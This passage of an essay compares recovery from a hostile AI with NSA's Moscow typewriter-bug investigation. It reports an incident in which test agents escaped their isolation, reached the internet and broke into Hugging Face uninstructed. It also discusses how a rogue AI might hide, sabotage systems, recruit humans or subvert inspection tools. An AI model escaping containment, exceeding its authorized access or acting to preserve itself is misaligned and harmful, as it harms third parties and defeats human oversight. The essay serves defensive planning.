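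Gruetzemacher writes that the one sure way to prevent this is to leave some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely. He also writes that replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone. That would mean distrusting all equipment across a country or the whole world. He thinks governments would be unlikely to attempt such a replacement unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

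His estimate of "nearly complete" confidence depends on where the new equipment comes from. NSA could buy typewriters from a factory in Kentucky that the KGB did not control. If the AI had also altered the computers that run the chip factories, new machines might be no safer than the old ones.

Gruetzemacher takes his precedents from nuclear strategy, stock-market trading halts and emergency reactor shutdowns. None of these plans appears to use the Moscow embassy as a precedent, so the comparison here is an analogy, not an established view in the field.

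### What AI agents could do by 2026

Some of the best evidence comes from a security test that went wrong, which OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on isolated virtual computers, with reduced safeguards. The agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied software, and reached the internet. Nobody had told them to attack another company, but they then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

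On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. By July 12 agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and a week later they had the same kind of access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The agents broke in without anyone having to visit a building or touch a machine.

Formal tests have given similar results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a software flaw from developing an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a wide 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months.

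Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a large practical advance in finding flaws. Organizations using it reported far more serious flaws than before, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, and earlier models were already good at finding them. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Other assessments differ mainly in emphasis. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* says the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The British government's AI Security Institute reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the testers could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems. The July break-ins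 partly answered that question, because the agents got into a real company's live systems, although the exposed credentials helped them.

### Software, firmware and physical implants

The Moscow implants were all physical objects. An AI working over a network would start by changing software. It might also change firmware, the software stored in a device's chips that starts the device and runs parts such as disks and network cards. Each kind of change needs a different remedy.

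| What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Does reinstalling the operating system remove it? | Could an X-ray show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Remote access | Usually | No |
| Firmware | Remote access and a way past the device's protections | No | No |
| Physical parts | A factory, or someone who can handle the machine | No | Often |

The intrusions that OpenAI describes went through software and stolen credentials. They are strong evidence that AI agents can alter software across many machines, weaker evidence about firmware, and almost no evidence about physical implants.

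A remote attack can become a physical one at a factory. If an AI altered the design files for a circuit board, workers would unknowingly build the altered board. Inspectors could then look for the physical change, but only if they had a copy of the original design that the AI had not reached.

### A base out of reach

Fort Meade protected NSA's work because the KGB could not easily get physical access to equipment there. Distance gives no such protection on a network. In July the agents started on computers that OpenAI meant to keep isolated, and they reached another company through services that connected the two. A recovery center that shares a cloud provider or login system with the damaged site could be as exposed as that site.

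But the base could be nearby, even in a locked warehouse across the street. Engineers could stock it with computers that have never been online, printed manuals, and copies of essential software. An AI that works only through networks would have no direct way to alter them, so the warehouse could be a better base than a modern data center on another continent.

Someone has to prepare such a base before it is needed, because after a compromise it would be hard to show that an ordinary building full of connected computers had stayed clean. The base's managers would also have to control everything that came in later, including memory sticks and repair equipment.

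Recovery planners would also need to keep their plans from the AI. NSA gave Ambassador Hartman a handwritten note, and Maneki reports that after the discovery a technical writer briefed senior NSA officials one at a time in a soundproof test chamber. Both methods would work against an AI that reads email. They would be very slow for a recovery involving thousands of people, and some of those people would probably go back to using their phones.

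OpenAI had outside help in July, including from the security firm CrowdStrike. Most attacks leave many organizations untouched, and any of them could serve as a base. The premise is seriously in doubt only if the AI has spread so widely that nobody can tell which organizations it hasn't reached.

### Genuine machines and clean copies

NSA compared suspect machines against X-rays, photographs and notes of genuine ones. Engineers can compare software much more exactly by running it through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of numbers and letters. With a good hash function, changing one character in the program gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same string. If an engineer wrote down the original string on paper years ago, it can serve as the known-good standard.

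Engineers would still have to know when the compromise began to choose a safe backup. OpenAI dates the agents' first unintended internet access to May 26, and its security alert came on July 19, 54 days later. A June backup of the affected systems would have been made after the trouble started. An internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in July did not know what it meant. The first typewriter implant had worked for nearly eight years before anyone found it, and few organizations could restore their computer systems from a copy that old.

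A clean copy may also be easy to attack again. After the outage, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the software service. OpenAI reports that it had finished the rebuild by July 8, and agents regained internet access through the service that same day. The agents also set up a new way to exchange messages.

A genuine Selectric was safe as long as nobody physically tampered with it, so replacing the bugged typewriters would have failed if the Americans had sent the new ones through Soviet customs in unsealed boxes. Restoring software carries a further risk, because a genuine program may contain a flaw that lets an attacker in from anywhere, and an exact copy will contain the same flaw.

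Old copies of software are especially risky because they lack recent repairs. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. An engineer who restored software from 2025 might avoid anything an AI had added in 2026, but would also bring back flaws that companies had since repaired. Installing the repairs would mean trusting newer software. The embassy's staff never faced this choice, because a typewriter did not become easier to bug while it sat in a warehouse.

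Data creates a similar problem. A secretary could copy an old telegram on a new typewriter without any risk that the paper would alter the machine, but some computer files can carry programs or exploit flaws in the software that opens them. Engineers could reduce this risk by moving only plain text and numbers to the new machines, or by printing the most important records and typing them in again. That might be practical for a list of bank balances, but not for a hospital's scans.

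### People, access and time

The sixteen typewriters known to have been bugged arrived over more than seven years. The KGB needed about half an hour with each one, and someone had to be in the room. At that rate, one technician would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to alter 10,000 machines. A program that can alter one computer may be able to alter 10,000 identical ones at nearly the same time, with little extra work.

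This premise therefore fails for software and probably for some firmware. Its failure also changes how many altered machines inspectors should expect to find. About one in twenty of the embassy's typewriters had an implant, but a remote attack might alter almost none of the machines or almost all of them, depending on whether they shared a flaw.

Widespread tampering would be easier to notice. If an AI had altered 9,000 of 10,000 computers, an inspector with a reliable method who checked ten at random would have about one chance in ten billion of picking only clean ones. But the AI may need only a few hiding places, as in Gruetzemacher's example. If a single computer in the 10,000 has the program that restarts the AI, inspectors who check 1,000 at random will miss that computer 90 percent of the time.

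The premise is much stronger for physical implants, because an AI would need robots, control of a factory or human help to plant them. It could hire workers online without telling them what they were doing, or bribe or threaten an employee. The KGB recruited people who worked at the embassy, and an AI with money and a convincing story might do the same.

Someone working for a hostile AI would still have to get to the equipment. NSA's seals, guards and marked staples were meant to expose anyone who opened a crate, and they would work just as well against this intruder. An honest courier who never leaves the cargo would also be as useful as ever. The weak point would be any record of the shipment on a connected computer, because an AI could change the list of seal numbers to match a forged seal. A paper list would avoid this.

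### Inspection tools

The X-ray equipment at Fort Meade was crude, which was an advantage because it recorded each picture chemically on Polaroid film, without a computer. To hide the implant from the searchers, the KGB would have had to tamper with the film or the machine in Maryland.

Many modern scanners rely on software to produce their images. A CT scanner, for example, measures X-rays from many angles and calculates an image from them. Altered software could leave a part out of the image or substitute an image of a clean machine, and inspectors would see no sign of tampering.

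Inspectors could test the scanner by hiding a coil in a clean machine and checking whether it showed up. This would catch a scanner that left out everything unusual, but not one that showed test coils and left out only a particular implant. Inspectors could also go back to film, which still works, or use scanners that had never been connected to a network.

The Moscow methods would help little with software. A memory chip with altered contents looks the same on an X-ray as a genuine one, and nobody can read billions of bits by eye. An engineer needs a second computer to check the first one's software, and then needs some way to know that the second is clean. NSA's searchers did not have this problem because they were looking for hardware they could see, such as a coil.

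One answer is to do the checking with several very different computers. Suppose each of three computers has a 10 percent chance of having been altered by an AI. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three have been altered is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if all three contain the same flawed chip, it could be as high as one in ten. Old computers and simple single-purpose ones would help, since they are less likely to share flaws with the machines under suspicion.

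Investigators already use AI systems to examine attacks by AI systems. Hugging Face investigated its intrusion with Z.ai's model GLM 5.2, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Using another developer's model was sensible because OpenAI models had carried out the attack. That choice would be less reassuring if GLM 5.2 had learned behavior similar to theirs, or if the attacking agents had reached the computer running it.

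Gruetzemacher discusses a more extreme tool, an AI that would hunt down and delete a rogue one. He warns that it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, which would give the defenders a second system to worry about. The X-ray film used in Project Gunman carried far less risk.

### Sabotage and working on paper

The KGB had good reason to keep the embassy's typewriters working, because it could learn nothing from a broken one. NSA could therefore spend months replacing and searching equipment while seven bugged typewriters stayed in use in Moscow, and the harm was limited to the exposure of what secretaries typed on them.

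A hostile AI might instead delete records, lock people out of their computers or interfere with the power supply. If it detected that people were preparing to remove it, it might act before they were ready. Defenders would then have to disconnect machines quickly, even if that meant losing evidence, whereas NSA had wanted to preserve everything for study.

An AI trying to survive would have some of the KGB's reasons to keep quiet. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained AI would probably not make itself known, which could tempt officials to restore service too early. But an AI can also cause damage without planning to, and that damage can expose it, just as a bug that crashed its typewriter would have risked discovery. The July 4 outage at OpenAI came from the volume of the agents' activity and helped alert the security team to the problem.

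When the embassy's staff stopped trusting their machines in 1987, they wrote by hand and sent messages by courier. This worked because embassy work is mostly writing. Pharmacists can fill some prescriptions from paper records, but grid operators cannot balance electricity supply and demand with handwritten messages. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe, and that widespread power cuts could affect medical care, food and water for billions of people.

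A government could prepare to do only its most essential work on paper at first, such as giving orders, paying for emergency supplies and deciding which systems to reconnect first. It would need printed contact lists and people who had practiced working this way. Gruetzemacher also describes a slow form of lost control in which people come to depend on AI and forget how to do the work themselves. Switching to paper and couriers would help little if that had already happened.

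He recommends spending on food supply, medicines and backup power before any emergency. This would save lives in a shutdown and, he argues, make officials more willing to order one. In 1987 Secretary Shultz could cut off the embassy's communications in an afternoon because the worst result was slow diplomacy, but nobody would shut down a national power grid that readily.

### Replacing equipment on a national scale

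The United States is already replacing suspect equipment in many places at once. In a 2020 law, Congress created a program, known as "Rip and Replace", to pay telecommunications companies to remove equipment that posed a national security risk, mainly from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. The program resembles total equipment distrust in that companies do not need to find an implant before removing a device. However, it covers certain suppliers' products wherever they are, instead of every device at one site.

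Congress first gave the program $1.9 billion, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs it, had approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion. Companies could at first receive only about 39.5 percent of their approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion, which the FCC has since repaid with money from an auction of radio frequencies.

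Once the full funding arrived, most companies had until May 8, 2026, to finish. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that, as of mid-June, companies had certified that the work was complete for 53 of 126 applications, or 42 percent. Only 12 had finished all the paperwork. By late May the FCC had received 57,743 claims for payment and approved $1.49 billion, about 30 percent of the estimated cost.

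The pace had picked up. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) lists 13 completed projects for the previous December. But many companies still needed more time. In May the FCC granted 26 extensions of up to six months and said it did not plan to grant more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*. It granted four more in June, according to Neenan's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026).

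Work was still under way in late August, when the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026) told companies to send their next progress updates by September 28. Level 3 Communications, one of the larger participants, has until May 2027 to finish, and the program is paying for less than 30 percent of the company's estimated costs.

| | Moscow embassy, 1984 | Telecom replacement program |
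|---|---|---|
| Equipment | About ten tons of office and communications equipment for one embassy | Huawei and ZTE equipment in networks across the country |
| Time | NSA's staff had 100 days | Began in 2022; 42 percent of the main group of projects complete by June 2026 |
| Supply | 50 of about 250 typewriters available | 35 percent of companies reporting trouble getting equipment |
| Secrecy | Secret from the adversary and most of the staff | Public |
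| Tampering with replacements | Seals, guards and X-rays for every shipment | The program pays mainly for changing suppliers |

The telecom companies have had a problem much like the typewriter shortage of 1984. In the latest progress updates, about 35 percent of them reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 percent six months earlier. Fifteen percent reported too few workers, 15 percent reported problems with weather, and 11 percent were waiting for permits or access to sites. Some companies may have had more than one of these problems.

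In an emergency, a government could provide money immediately and waive the permits, but it could not control the weather or train thousands of technicians in a week. In 1984 NSA could not find enough typewriters for a single embassy, and in this case every government would be competing for the same equipment.

The telecom program is also easier than recovery from a hostile AI. The companies know which brands to remove, they can keep using their other computers, and nobody has to assume the replacements are compromised too. They can usually keep the old equipment running until the new equipment is ready. After an AI attack, officials might have none of these advantages.

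Even so, custody has been hard to maintain. A Utah provider admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC also proposed a $14,000 penalty against another company for refusing to let inspectors in. These are two cases among more than a hundred projects, but NSA had kept track of ten tons of equipment, down to the staples.

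In September, leaders of the House committee that oversees the FCC proposed giving Congress more control over the agency's list of banned products (Neenan 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). Choosing which equipment to distrust is a political decision as well as a technical one, and a list that covered nearly every computer in the country would cause a much bigger political dispute.

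Still, a country could avoid replacing everything by erasing and reinstalling software on many machines and keeping new hardware for the places where an undetected change would do the most harm. NSA similarly gave its 50 typewriters to the most sensitive offices. A trusted zone like the embassy's upper floors could start with a few hundred computers and grow as more clean equipment became available.

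### Whether Moscow makes the problem look too easy or too hard

Recovery would probably be harder than it was in Moscow if the AI has had months of access to many networks. The KGB's bugs stayed in the objects where they were planted, and an embassy employee could carry a bugged typewriter out of the building. An AI might be able to return through any flaw engineers missed, and it could adapt to their repairs much faster than Soviet engineers could redesign an implant.

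In other ways the KGB had the stronger position. It operated in its own capital, its government supplied the embassy's heat and electricity, and Soviet workers poured the concrete. The Americans in Moscow could not turn off the KGB's listening posts, but a hostile AI would depend on data centers and power lines that people could physically reach and switch off. That ability would help less if the AI had spread to thousands of places or if switching off the power would kill people.

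The agents in the July incident were also less disciplined than the KGB. OpenAI reports that they got in one another's way, and one complained on the message board that others had ignored its requests to pause. Many misread how OpenAI would grade the test, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain after they had the answers they needed. An adversary like this may do a lot of damage, but it is unlikely to stay hidden for eight years.

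It would be a mistake to plan on AI agents remaining clumsy, because they could improve quickly. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon. Maneki quotes General Faurer, NSA's former director, who warned in 1986 against "being disdainful too often" of adversaries after the Soviets had repeatedly surprised American experts.

Defenders will have better tools too, because the same models that develop exploits can help companies repair software before an attack. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was useful for showing which suspected flaws were real. These tools are most valuable while people still have good reason to trust them. An organization that uses them now to repair its software, and stores clean copies and printed records offline, would be much closer to NSA's position in 1984 than one that waits until after a compromise.
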